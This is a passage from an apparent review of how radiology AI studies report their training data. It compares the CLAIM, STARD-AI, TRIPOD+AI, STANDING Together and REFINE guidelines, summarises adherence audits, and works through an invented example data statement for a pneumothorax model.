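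Authors' answers to these items may not help readers much. The plan for *AUDIT-AI*, a study that will test commercial software for detecting AI-written text in scientific papers, states under item 15b that the vendors do not disclose how they developed their detectors. TRIPOD+AI likewise allows authors to state that they don't know something. Such answers are honest and follow both guidelines, but they tell readers nothing about the training data. Fehr and colleagues found no public information about the training data of half the European radiology products they examined, so researchers testing such products independently would often have to give the same answer.

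### Where the images came from

Under item 7 of CLAIM, authors should name their data sources, including public datasets and synthetic images, and describe how well the data fit the model's intended use and target population. The item doesn't distinguish between training and test data, so it covers both. Describing the fit is harder and more useful than naming the sources because authors have to specify a population.

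Under item 8, authors state their inclusion and exclusion criteria and how, where and when they identified potentially eligible patients or studies. They also state whether they used a consecutive series, a random sample, or a convenience series (the patients who were easiest to obtain).

TRIPOD+AI is more specific on these points. Authors should describe their data "separately for the development and evaluation datasets" (item 5a) and report the start and end dates of collection (5b) and the number and location of the hospitals (6a). To satisfy item 5a, a team that trained a model on ChestX-ray14 and tested it at its own hospital would have to describe both datasets. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds that authors who reuse existing data should justify the choice and comment on whether the data suit the new purpose, particularly if the data come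 from another country or setting.

Item 9 of STARD-AI covers where and when the researchers found "potentially eligible participants". In an accuracy study, the participants are normally the people tested, so authors could apply this item to the test data alone. Item 11 refers more loosely to "the data" and covers whether they came from routine care, a purpose-built collection or an open repository.

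All three guidelines also cover exclusions. STARD-AI's item 7 usefully separates excluded participants, such as everyone under 18, from excluded data, such as blurred images, which authors are more likely to forget to mention. CLAIM's item 35 is the most exact because it has authors report the number of patients, examinations or images removed under each criterion. But none of the three calls for the ages or sexes of the excluded patients, so a reader may learn that a team discarded 400 badly positioned radiographs without learning that they came mostly from frail, elderly people.

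The 2024 version of CLAIM added item 13, on how the images were taken. Its examples include the scanner's manufacturer, the MRI sequence and the thickness of CT slices, but not whether a chest radiograph is an AP or a PA view. Authors should still report the view, because the item covers all relevant settings. STARD-AI has similar items on devices (item 13) and acquisition protocols (item 14). TRIPOD+AI has no item on scanners. The closest is item 9b, on how and when researchers measured each "predictor", a term better suited to measurements such as blood pressure than to images such as radiographs.

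### Who labelled them

Five CLAIM items concern labels. These ask authors to describe how they obtained the reference standard (item 14), explain why they chose it and what errors it may contain (15), give the annotators' number, qualifications and instructions (16), describe how they annotated the test set (17), and report how much annotators disagreed with each other and with themselves (18).

It is unclear how many of these items apply to training labels, so two careful authors could follow the same checklist and report different things. Tejani and colleagues define a reference standard as the benchmark for measuring a model's performance, which would limit items 14 to 16 to the test data. But under item 22, on model design, a model's outputs should match the form of the reference standard in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. That makes sense only if training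 labels count as part of the reference standard.

The only item that mentions labels extracted from radiologists' reports by a program is item 17, which is explicitly about the "test set". That is odd, because developers mainly use such programs on training data. This is partly made up for by items 32 and 33, under which authors should explain any systematic differences between the annotations in the training data and those in the test data. A team that used a program for its training labels and radiologists for its test labels should disclose that there if it hasn't already.

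TRIPOD+AI covers training labels more clearly. It calls the label an "outcome", and all three of its items on outcomes apply to development studies. Item 8a also includes whether the outcome was assessed in the same way across sociodemographic groups, which would reveal what Jones and Glocker call an annotation disparity. Neither CLAIM nor STARD-AI has an equivalent.

Under item 8b, if the outcome depends on someone's judgment, authors should describe that person's qualifications and demographic characteristics. This is easy for a panel of three radiologists, but hardly practical for labels extracted from reports that hundreds of doctors dictated over a decade.

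STARD-AI's item 12 covers who annotated "the dataset", how experienced they were, and whether they did it during clinical care or afterwards. A radiologist reading an image during care usually knows why the doctor ordered it and may have the patient's earlier images for comparison, while someone labelling it years later may have only the image itself.

### Splits and sample sizes

Authors who follow CLAIM describe how they divided the data into training, tuning and test sets, justify the proportions, and note any systematic differences between the sets (item 19). They also state the level at which the sets are separate, which should generally be the patient level or higher (item 20). Under the expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist, authors also confirm that no individual's data leaked between the sets, including the tuning data.

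CLAIM's item on sample size (item 21) covers only the test set, whereas TRIPOD+AI's (item 10) covers both development and evaluation data and requires authors to justify that each was large enough. Park and Suh (2024), in *Reporting Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Studies in Healthcare*, defend CLAIM's narrower rule, which Park helped to write. They argue that calculating a training sample size in advance may not suit modern deep learning, and that starting from a pretrained model makes the calculation even harder.

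This is a good reason not to require a sample size calculation, but authors can still report how many training images they used. CLAIM covers this number indirectly, through the proportions in item 19 and the counts in item 35. Item 21 of TRIPOD+AI is more informative because authors report the number of participants and the number with the outcome for each analysis, including tuning. These counts matter because a training set of 20,000 radiographs might come from only 5,000 patients, of whom 60 had the disease.

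### Who the patients were

CLAIM has the strictest wording on demographics. Under its item 36, authors give the demographic and clinical characteristics of cases "in each partition and dataset", which plainly includes training data. STARD-AI's item 25 covers the "training, validation and test set, if applicable", and adds technical characteristics. The phrase "if applicable" makes it easy for authors to leave out the training data if they are testing a product that somebody else trained.

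TRIPOD+AI's item 20b covers participants overall and, where applicable, "for each data source or setting". If a team takes all its images from one hospital and splits them at random, a single table of all the patients would satisfy this item but not CLAIM's. Separate tables for the training and test sets would add little in that case, because a random split of a large dataset gives similar groups. They would add more if the team had trained on older images and tested on newer ones.

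None of the three guidelines has a fixed list of patient attributes that every study must report. CLAIM mentions sex and under-represented racial or ethnic groups as possible sources of bias, and TRIPOD+AI refers to "demographics". This allows for differences in national law, but researchers can claim to have met the same item whether they report only age and sex or add ethnicity and insurance.

Several items concern how well datasets match each other or a population. TRIPOD+AI asks authors to identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors (item 16). If they are evaluating a model, it also asks them to compare the patients' characteristics in the two datasets (item 20c). STARD-AI has a similar item for external testing (item 29). Its item on whether the datasets represent the intended population (item 28) refers only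 to the distribution of the disease, so a dataset containing only men could meet it if the right proportion of them had a pneumothorax.

TRIPOD+AI also sets a lower standard for training data than for test data. According to its glossary, training data are "ideally" representative of the population in which doctors will use the model, whereas evaluation data "should be" representative of it. If a group is scarce or absent in the development data, the expanded checklist recommends evaluating the model on representative data from that group.

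### Documenting the dataset itself

These checklists are for researchers writing papers, who often use data that someone else collected years earlier and can't report what the dataset's makers never wrote down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a dataset's makers write a document explaining why they created it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

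STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023) apply this idea to health data, with a focus on bias. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who document datasets, and 11 are for people who use them. Alderman and colleagues, who later published the recommendations with explanations, took many of the 18 from datasheets and Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet for health data.

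More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but fewer voted. The three online rounds had 194, 106 and 71 participants, and the third dealt with only one late proposal. An item was dropped online only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none reached that threshold. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may accept most of what they are shown. The final meeting was stricter, requiring 70% of votes to keep an item. Its 26 participants discussed 32 candidate items and dropped three.

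The recommendations on documentation address the problems that reviewers found in the COVID-19 collections. They distinguish a dataset's origin (the hospital visit or trial that first produced the data) from its source datasets (the existing collections its makers copied from). Someone who merged the Kermany images with Cohen's would have to name both collections, explain how they chose and combined them (1.1e), and summarize the groups of patients in the result (1.2a). A developer could then see that the patients without COVID-19 were small children.

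Documentation should also state whether attributes such as sex and ethnicity are available for each person or only as totals, and what proportion of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" (1.2b). It should explain who chose which labels to include and how the labels were generated, and identify any at high risk of bias (1.3f). If publishing an attribute could identify or endanger people, the dataset's makers should give totals instead.

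People who use datasets should also make sure that this kind of documentation accompanies every dataset they use over the life of a product (2.1a), report which groups are under-represented (2.2b), and explain how the dataset's purpose differs from the model's intended use (2.3b). Alderman and colleagues recognize that companies may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but consider a descriptive summary valuable even when they don't share the data.

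These recommendations are based on the principle that no dataset is free of limitations, so readers should value a frank account of them and treat "absence of this information as a limitation". For example, a developer can't assume that a dataset with no ethnicity field is balanced. Alderman and colleagues add that failing to meet a recommendation shouldn't count against a dataset if its makers document and explain the failure. This gives makers a reason to be candid, but it goes slightly too far. If a hospital explains that it never recorded ethnicity, users know the field didn't get lost in copying, but they still can't compare ethnic groups.

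Alderman and colleagues describe the recommendations as a prompt for inquiry rather than a checklist, and want a reflective answer to each one instead of a yes or no. Such answers would be more informative than ticked boxes but harder for an editor to check. They also take time to write, and Alderman and colleagues concede that small teams may struggle to find that time.

### Pretraining data and foundation models

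A foundation model is a large model that its developers pretrain on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. RAD-DINO, the encoder whose pretraining data overlapped with so many public test images, is a small example. CLAIM comes closest to covering pretraining data in item 24, which calls for authors who start from an existing model to give the source of its starting weights, the numbers learned in earlier training. An author could satisfy this by writing "RAD-DINO", and the reader would then have to find the developers' list of images to discover the overlap.

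TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI don't mention pretraining. An author could treat it as one of the "model building steps" in TRIPOD+AI's item 12c, or as part of "any training" in STARD-AI's item 15b, but neither phrase makes clear that the patients in the pretraining data matter. STANDING Together's recommendation 2.1a covers pretraining data because it applies to every dataset used in a product's life. However, Alderman and colleagues did not have foundation models specifically in mind, and expect the recommendations may need updating for them.

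In *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 54 experts, most of them in radiology AI, and produced a 44-item checklist. They distinguish pretraining from later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task or dataset, and distinguish both from prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. These distinctions help because a team that only writes prompts for a commercial chatbot has no training data of its own to describe. REFINE is meant to complement CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, which Mese and colleagues consider too limited on generative AI.

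One of REFINE's six sections covers the integrity of datasets, including contamination, which happens when test material was already in a model's training data. Park and Suh had recommended in 2024 that researchers try to find out whether this had happened and disclose what they learned. They cite a study that tested ChatGPT on radiology questions as an example of good practice. The researchers explained that the questions weren't publicly accessible, so OpenAI probably hadn't trained the model on them. Horiuchi and colleagues could not have said the same, because their quiz cases were already online.

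Mese and colleagues also mention the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain nothing new. If the cutoff is in June and a journal first publishes a case that October, the case can't have been in the data. The date is useful for ruling out contamination, but it doesn't show which patients were in the training data, and authors who use a commercial model usually can't find out.

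Other groups have also written guidelines for language models. Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues (2026) also used a Delphi survey for *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*. Mese and colleagues list several more, including TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models, MI-CLEAR-LLM for studies of accuracy, and DEAL, which has separate sets of items for people who develop a model and people who use one off the shelf. An author testing a chatbot on radiology cases may therefore have to choose between at least five guidelines, some of which overlap.

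### The guidelines compared

The table shows how far each guideline covers training data, with item numbers in parentheses. "Unclear" means authors could reasonably apply the item to test data only.

| Information | CLAIM | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes (7) | Yes (11) | Yes, separately from test data (5a) | Yes (1.1d, 1.1e) |
| Dates | Yes, when authors identified patients or studies (8) | Unclear (9) | Yes, start and end of collection (5b) | Yes, in the explanation of 1.1a |
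| Demographics | Yes, for each partition and dataset (36) | Yes, "if applicable" (25) | Yes, overall and for each source (20b) | Yes, including missing groups (1.2a–c) |
| Labels | Unclear (14–16, 18); test data only (17) | Yes, for "the dataset" (12) | Yes, including differences between groups (8a–b) | Yes, including risk of bias (1.3f) |
| Exclusions | Yes, with numbers (8, 35) | Unclear (7, 24) | Yes (6b, 20a) | Yes, including excluded groups (1.1e, 1.3e) |
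| Reused data | Name the dataset (7) | State whether the source is an open repository (11) | Justify the reuse (5a, expanded checklist) | Name source datasets and compare purposes (1.1e, 2.3b) |
| Pretraining data | Source of starting weights (24) | Not by name (15b) | Not by name (12c) | By implication (2.1a) |

### A data statement, before and after

Suppose a team in northern England trains a model to detect pneumothorax and describes its data as follows. The study, hospital and public collection are invented.

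> After excluding low-quality images, we used 20,000 chest radiographs from our hospital and a public dataset. Experts labelled the images. We split the data into training, validation and test sets (80:10:10) and fine-tuned a pretrained network.

A reader can't tell when anyone took the images, which public dataset the team used, whether the patients included children, or how many of them had a pneumothorax. Here is a version that aims to meet the strictest items of the four guidelines:

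> The model is for adults who have a chest radiograph in an emergency department in northern England. We used 20,000 radiographs, one per patient. The emergency department of Eastgate Hospital, Leeds, took 12,000 of them between January 2016 and December 2020 on machines from two manufacturers. The other 8,000 came from version 2 of the public Lakeside collection, from one hospital in Ohio (2008 to 2014). We added them because Eastgate had few cases of pneumothorax. Lakeside's makers released compressed images with no details of the machines. Eastgate had 13,000 consecutive eligible adults. We excluded 600 with no final report and 400 whose image cut off part of a lung. Those 400 had a median age of 74, and 310 had a portable radiograph. We also excluded 700 children from Lakeside's 8,700 patients. A program labelled Eastgate's training and tuning images from radiologists' reports, and Lakeside's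 makers used the same program. Two radiologists checked 500 of Eastgate's training labels and found errors in 21 of 235 for women and 19 of 265 for men. The same two, a woman with 15 years' experience and a man with 8, labelled every test image without seeing the reports or the model's output. A third, a woman with 20 years' experience, settled their 62 disagreements. We split Eastgate's patients at random and used Lakeside's only for training. We did not calculate a training sample size, but used every eligible patient not set aside for tuning or testing. The test set has 100 patients with a pneumothorax, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. We did no external testing because no other hospital had agreed to share images. We started from a public encoder that its developers had pretrained on 500,000 chest radiographs. Their list of images includes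 Lakeside's but none of Eastgate's, so it contains no test images. They did not publish the patients' ages, sexes or ethnicities. Eastgate's patients chose their own ethnic group from a list. Lakeside's makers released no data on race or ethnicity, and we do not know whether they collected any. Women make up 45% of the training patients, compared with 51% of adults who have chest radiographs in the region's emergency departments.

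| | Training, Eastgate | Training, Lakeside | Tuning, Eastgate | Internal test, Eastgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Median age | 58 | 49 | 57 | 58 |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 48% | 46% |
| White | 70% | Unknown | 71% | 69% |
| Asian | 12% | Unknown | 11% | 13% |
| Black | 8% | Unknown | 8% | 8% |
| Other ethnic group | 3% | Unknown | 3% | 4% |
| Ethnicity missing | 7% | 100% | 7% | 6% |
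| Portable radiograph | 30% | 20% | 31% | 29% |
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 400 | 800 | 98 | 100 |

The longer statement would take up about a page, and most of it could go in a supplement, which both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI allow. The exact dates, the check of label errors by sex and the description of the radiologists follow TRIPOD+AI. The numbers excluded and the separate columns for each partition follow CLAIM, and the explanation of how patients' ethnicity was recorded follows STANDING Together. Naming the encoder would have satisfied CLAIM's item 24, so the comparison with the encoder's list of images goes beyond what that item requires.

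The fuller account also reveals weaknesses that were missing from the short one. "Experts labelled the images" is true only of the test set. The "low-quality" images came mostly from older patients who had portable radiographs and are likely to be sicker than the rest. Pneumothorax is twice as common in the training images from Lakeside as in those from Eastgate, so the model could have learned to treat signs of image compression as a clue to the disease. If Black patients have the same rate of pneumothorax as everyone else, only about eight of the 100 test patients with the condition are Black, far too few to show whether the model misses more cases in that group.

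## Do published studies follow the guidelines?

Researchers use adherence audits to measure how much papers disclose. They collect papers on a topic, check each one against a guideline item by item, and record which items its authors reported. The resulting percentage depends partly on the auditors' rules.

### How an audit scores a paper

Suppose a paper fully covers 20 of the 42 items in the 2020 version of CLAIM and partly covers six, and another four don't apply to it.

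| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Partial reporting counts, all items in the total | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Partial reporting counts, inapplicable items left out | 26 of 38 (68%) |
| Only full reporting counts, all items in the total | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Only full reporting counts, inapplicable items left out | 20 of 38 (53%) |

Auditors usually call the number of items a study reports its "score" and the percentage of applicable items it reports its "compliance". *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a commentary, favors compliance because some items can't apply to every study. For example, a hospital testing a commercial product is unlikely to have anything to report about the model's starting weights. Compliance is fairer to authors, but an auditor who marks items "not applicable" too readily will inflate it.

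Auditors can also disagree widely about the same paper. In *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, five people scored studies with CLEAR, a checklist for research that extracts numerical features from images. Their scores ranged from 45.7% to 82.2% for one study and from 50.0% to 94.4% for another. The team then agreed on common scoring rules.

CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system, and it has no official method for adding up items. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* treats this as a defect and calls for a score. *Reporting checklists* (2025), another commentary, argues that a checklist is meant mainly to guide research in progress rather than to grade it afterwards. A total is a poor guide to how well a study reports its training data, because every item has the same weight, so naming the type of AI in the title counts as much as describing the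 patients in each part of the dataset.

### The umbrella review of CLAIM

The largest audit is *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review, or a review of other reviews. The team searched until August 2024 for reviews that had applied CLAIM to imaging papers, found 35 they could use, and analyzed them at two levels. The review-level analysis used each review's overall results, which covered more papers but could count the same paper more than once. The study-level analysis used only reviews that gave a completed checklist for every paper, so the team could remove duplicates and examine individual items.

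| | Review level | Study level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 33 | 15 |
| Papers | 1,458 evaluations | 421 unique papers |
| Median score, out of 42 | 26 | 26 |
| Median compliance | 66% | 68% |

The typical paper left out about a third of the items that applied to it, and 40 of the 421 papers reported fewer than half. Average compliance in the individual reviews ranged from 41% to 81%, though some of that spread probably comes from differences in how the auditors scored papers. Only three of the 28 reviews with more than one reader measured how well the readers agreed.

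The reviews assessed all the papers against the 2020 version of CLAIM, not the 2024 one. The papers date from 1997 to 2024, which means many were published before the checklist existed.

The table shows the items most relevant to training data, with their 2020 numbers. The last two columns give the correlation between a paper's publication year and whether it reported the item. A positive correlation means later papers reported the item more often, and an asterisk marks a *p*-value below 0.05.

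| Item | Reported by more than half of applicable papers? | Trend, all years | Trend after CLAIM appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources (7) | Yes | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Handling of missing data (13) | No | 0.13* | 0.11 |
| Source and qualifications of annotators (16) | Yes | −0.08 | −0.15* |
| Sample size and how authors chose it (19) | No | 0.22* | 0.25* |
| How authors divided the data (20) | Yes | 0.14* | −0.11 |
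| Level of the division, such as image or patient (21) | Yes | 0.35* | 0.12 |
| Flow of patients, with exclusions (33) | No | 0.36* | 0.20* |
| Demographic and clinical characteristics in each partition (34) | No | 0.20* | 0.13 |

Most authors name their data sources and explain how they divided the data, but don't describe the patients in each part. The umbrella review counted partial reporting as reporting, so the share of studies that fully reported demographics may be even lower. Studies gave slightly less information about annotators over time, which might be because more of them use public datasets that come with labels, though the review didn't test this.

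The result for item 21 is less reassuring than it looks because auditors marked the item "not applicable" in at least half of the papers, even though anyone who divides a dataset has to do it by image, by patient or by some larger unit. One team's scoring habits could explain these marks, since 222 of the 421 papers came from a single review of brain-tumor MRI.

That review also limits how far the study-level results apply to the rest of radiology. Only 49 of the papers were about the chest, and 37 of those came from Roberts and colleagues' review of COVID-19 models. None of the study-level reviews was about breast imaging. The results therefore describe brain-tumor research best and are a weak guide to current work on mammograms or ordinary chest radiographs.

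### Training data and test data

CLAIM's items mostly cover a paper's data as a whole, so an audit can easily miss that a paper describes its test patients but not its training patients. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) at least scored the parts of the checklist separately. It examined 325 papers published up to July 2024, using the 44-item version of CLAIM with some items split to make 53. The average paper reported 28.9 of the 53 items (55%).

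| Part of the checklist | Items | Average share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: data | 15 | 54% |
| Methods: reference standard | 5 | 57% |
| Methods: data partitions | 2 | 87% |
| Methods: testing data | 1 | 4% |
| Results: data | 2 | 50% |

The single item under "testing data" covers the intended sample size and how the authors determined it. The items on partitions cover how the authors divided the data, which they can explain fully without giving a single patient's age. These results therefore don't show that authors describe their training data well and their test data hardly at all.

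Only 8.2% of the papers explained how they handled missing data. Each item was scored 0 or 1, so a team with no missing data would have scored 0 unless it said so. Nineteen papers (5.8%) did not make clear where their data came from, which is harder to excuse.

Spaanderman and colleagues checked their own consistency more carefully than most auditors. Three reviewers scored the same 30 papers, discussed their differences, and scored them again several weeks later. Their agreement on CLAIM, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.58 to 0.80. A single reviewer scored each of the other papers. The 0.80 may be too optimistic for those, since the reviewers had already discussed the 30 papers they rescored.

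*Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery*, a review of AI for rectal cancer MRI, looked at training data. Thirty-four studies reported the number of training patients, with a median of 150. Three studies didn't give a usable count. One reported 28,080 images of lymph nodes, and another counted each side of a patient separately. The third split 644 images from 129 patients by image, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

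With about five images per patient, nearly everyone in that test set would also have been in the training set. The paper describes its method clearly enough to satisfy the CLAIM item on the level at which data are divided, and this disclosure lets readers see that the test results are unreliable. An audit that only counts reported items would score this paper higher than one that divided its data properly but didn't say how.

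Even papers with high compliance can all omit the same item. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray studies, average compliance with CLAIM was 73.3%, above the median in the umbrella review. The best paper reported 33 of 40 items. But none of the papers gave patients' demographic and clinical characteristics for each data partition.

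### Race in training and validation sets

Authors leave out race far more often than age or sex. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 cancer studies from 2016 to 2021, including some that didn't use imaging, and recorded what each study disclosed about the patients in its training or validation sets.

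| Attribute | Studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Age | 69 of 118 (58%) |
| Sex | 60 of 118 (51%) |
| Race | 6 of 118 (5%) |

The count includes any study that reported race for at least one of these sets, so fewer than six may have reported it for training data. The 5% is close to Walston and colleagues' finding that 8% of studies testing commercial products reported race or ethnicity. Race reporting was more common in ophthalmology. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.8% of 268 papers reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and 58.6% reported sex or gender.

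In the six cancer studies that gave race, 88% of the patients were white. Two of the studies supplied 71% of those patients, so the average is weak evidence about cancer datasets in general. D'Amiano and colleagues also restricted their search to articles classed as clinical trials or clinical studies, so they probably missed many papers in which a team only trains a model on a hospital's stored images, which is how most radiology models begin.

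### Checklists that authors fill in

Authors can fill in a reporting checklist themselves and submit it with the paper. In *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli (2024) examined papers whose authors said they had followed CLAIM. According to a summary by the European Society of Radiology, 70 papers (59%) mentioned some kind of adherence without offering proof.

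The researchers then compared completed checklists with the papers themselves. On average, 81% of the authors' claims were correct, ranging from 57% to 93%. *CLEAR guideline for radiomics* (Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues, 2024), a similar study of CLEAR, found larger discrepancies. Only three items had adherence below 50% according to the authors' own checklists, but the number rose to 15 after experts checked the papers.

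Even an accurate checklist may not give readers information they can use. A team might tick the item on missing data and write in its paper, "We excluded patients with incomplete records." The tick is correct, but a reader still doesn't know whether the team excluded five patients or 5,000, or whether they were mostly people whose race the hospital had failed to record. Similarly, a team could truthfully tick the demographics item after giving only the average age in each partition. But a hospital that wants to use the model on patients over 80 would need to know how many such patients were in the training data and how many of them had the disease.

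A completed checklist is still useful to an editor if someone checks its claims, which is quicker when it gives the page where each item appears. *Reporting checklists* points out that few journals publish completed checklists or their peer reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether editors use the guidelines.

### Do journal requirements help?

There is little direct evidence that requiring a checklist makes researchers report more in radiology AI papers, and none of the audits above tested whether it improves reporting of training data. One reason is that radiology journals rarely require an AI-specific guideline, according to Koçak, Köse and colleagues, so there are few cases to study.

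The umbrella review compared papers from before and after CLAIM's publication in 2020. Compliance was higher afterwards (*p* = 0.004), which *Reporting checklists* attributes to authors becoming more familiar with standard practice. But the number of items reported did not rise significantly, so some of the improvement may come from auditors marking more items as inapplicable. Compliance also did not rise with publication year after 2020, as it should have if familiarity with CLAIM were steadily spreading. The difference may instead reflect an improvement in reporting that began before CLAIM.

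Papers in journals with the highest impact factors followed the guidelines more closely. These journals may have stricter editors, but they may also attract teams with more experience and more staff to document their data. Compliance did not differ significantly between journal articles and preprints, which have not been through a journal's review. The sample included only 14 preprints, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

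Evidence from other kinds of research is somewhat more encouraging. Koçak, Köse and colleagues cite follow-up studies of STARD, which found slow but significant improvement, and a before-and-after study of a surgical journal that made reporting guidelines mandatory. These studies make it plausible that a requirement would help in radiology AI, although it couldn't supply details that a dataset's makers never recorded.

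A new guideline doesn't seem to change reporting much by itself, at least not quickly. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 124 radiology papers from before the release of TRIPOD-LLM in July 2024 with 122 from the five months after it. The share of papers that reported the model's exact version barely changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. Without the version, a reader can't use the model's knowledge cutoff to rule out contamination. However, five months is too short for a fair test, because many of the later papers would have been written before the guideline appeared.

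Research funders such as the NIH also set requirements. In the ophthalmology audit, the share of NIH-funded papers that gave race rose from 11.1% in 2020 to 72.1% in 2021, then fell to 18.2% in 2022. The 2021 figure represents 31 of 43 papers, but elsewhere in the audit Ong and colleagues count only 20 papers from that year, with or without NIH funding, that gave race, ethnicity or ancestry. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the apparent jump can't be used as evidence that funders' rules work.

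## Would good testing make training-data reporting unnecessary?

If a hospital's software finds a patient's collapsed lung, she has no reason to care whether its developers trained it on people like her. A description of the training data would seem to add nothing if researchers tested every product thoroughly on new images from other hospitals and gave separate results for each group of patients. Doctors already rely on blood tests that have been shown to be accurate, without needing to know how they were developed. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which compares performance between groups on several medical prediction tasks, calls evaluation by subgroup essential before a model enters clinical use.

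The make-up of the training data is also a poor guide to performance. Tools often do not perform best for the group that supplied the most data, although Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025) write in *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a European Society of Radiology subcommittee, that a tool developed on skewed data will perform better for the group on which it was trained. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares models that write text about chest radiographs. White patients supply the most images in MIMIC-CXR, yet none of the existing methods it tests does best on them. Scores are almost always highest for Black patients, who have fewer than half as many images. In PadChest, patients aged 65 and over have by far the most images but never get the highest scores. Text scores are an imperfect measure, since a group with more normal radiographs may have reports that are easier to write. But Alloula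 and colleagues, who tested diagnosis, also found that a group's share of the retraining data often made little difference.

A dataset can be misleading even if its demographics match the census. Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023), in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, give the example of an ethnic group that appears in the right proportion but whose members in the dataset are more likely to have been misdiagnosed, which a table of patient numbers would not show.

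If only one were possible, a good test of a model's performance in each patient group would be better than a full description of its training patients. Such tests are rare, as Walston and colleagues found for commercial products. The remedy is more testing, so the case for reporting training data has to rest on what even a good test can't provide.

### Are the test images new?

A test means little if the model has already trained on the test images, and readers can't rule this out unless they know which images it trained on. Such overlap has occurred in a COVID-19 study and in the pretraining data of the encoder RAD-DINO. The argument for disclosing training data is therefore strong for published tests on public datasets.

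A hospital running its own test can avoid images the developer trained on by using radiographs taken after the product's release. Independent testers can keep their images secret so that developers can't train on them. Rana and colleagues describe a British scheme, the NHS AI Award, which pays its final-stage funds only if a model meets accuracy and fairness targets on a reserved part of a national collection of COVID-19 chest images.

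New images don't make a test external, however. If a hospital in Leeds supplied some of the training data, a test on its latest patients is still internal. The result would be a good guide to how well the product works in Leeds, but a hospital in Lisbon might mistake it for evidence that the product works elsewhere. Readers need the names of the training hospitals to avoid this mistake, but not the patients' ages or ethnic groups.

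### Groups too small to test

Some groups have too few patients for a precise test, as the sample sizes for tuberculosis products showed. Even a perfect score can leave a lot of doubt. A model with a true sensitivity of *p* will find all *n* cases in a group with probability *p*ⁿ, if the cases are independent. The sensitivity at which this would happen one time in twenty is

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is 74% for 10 cases, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. A hospital whose product found all ten pneumothoraces in Black patients therefore couldn't rule out a sensitivity of about 75%.

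Information about the training data doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Knowing that a developer used data from 1,200 Black patients rather than 120 doesn't give the model's sensitivity for Black patients, and the evidence on balance suggests that it may not even show which of two models is better. The distance between groups in an encoder's output, which Alloula and colleagues measure, predicts more, but like a test it needs enough data from each group. Small samples make the estimated distance too high, and Alloula and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable for a skin dataset whose smallest group had 60 images.

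A count of zero is more useful. If a developer trained a product only on adults, a hospital has good reason not to use it on children until somebody has tested it on them. Training counts can therefore help hospitals decide which groups to test first, but they can't replace the test, and this use of them is the weakest argument for disclosure. Ideally, the tests would combine results from several sites.

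### Finding the cause of a gap

If a good test shows that a product misses more disease in one group, someone still has to work out why. Alderman and colleagues describe a well-known case from outside radiology, in which an algorithm for allocating health care underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had trained it to predict past health-care costs as a stand-in for need, but hospitals had spent too little on Black patients. Once researchers knew this, developers could choose a better label than cost, whereas adding more Black patients with the same label would not have helped.

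A model's sensitivity can depend heavily on labels that a buyer never sees. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) trained models to classify breast density on Emory University's mammogram dataset, after deliberately adding label errors to some groups of images. In one case, the images were grouped by the maker of the mammography machine, and the errors affected the largest group. Sensitivity for that group was 89.8% when the researchers set the decision threshold using correctly labelled tuning data, and 51.8% when the tuning labels had errors too. A tester who saw only the 51.8% might recommend collecting more images from those machines, although correcting the tuning labels and resetting the threshold would recover much of the lost sensitivity.

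This is good evidence for disclosing how a team labelled its training and tuning data and set its threshold. It is weaker evidence for publishing a table of patients' ages and sexes, which would have exposed neither fault. The developer can already inspect the data and is best placed to fix the fault. A hospital can often protect its patients without knowing the cause, by lowering the threshold or by not using the product for that group, but it can't check the developer's explanation. Even full access to the data may not reveal the cause. Weng and colleagues had full access and still couldn't fully explain the gaps between men and women in pneumothorax detection.

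### Faults that many models share

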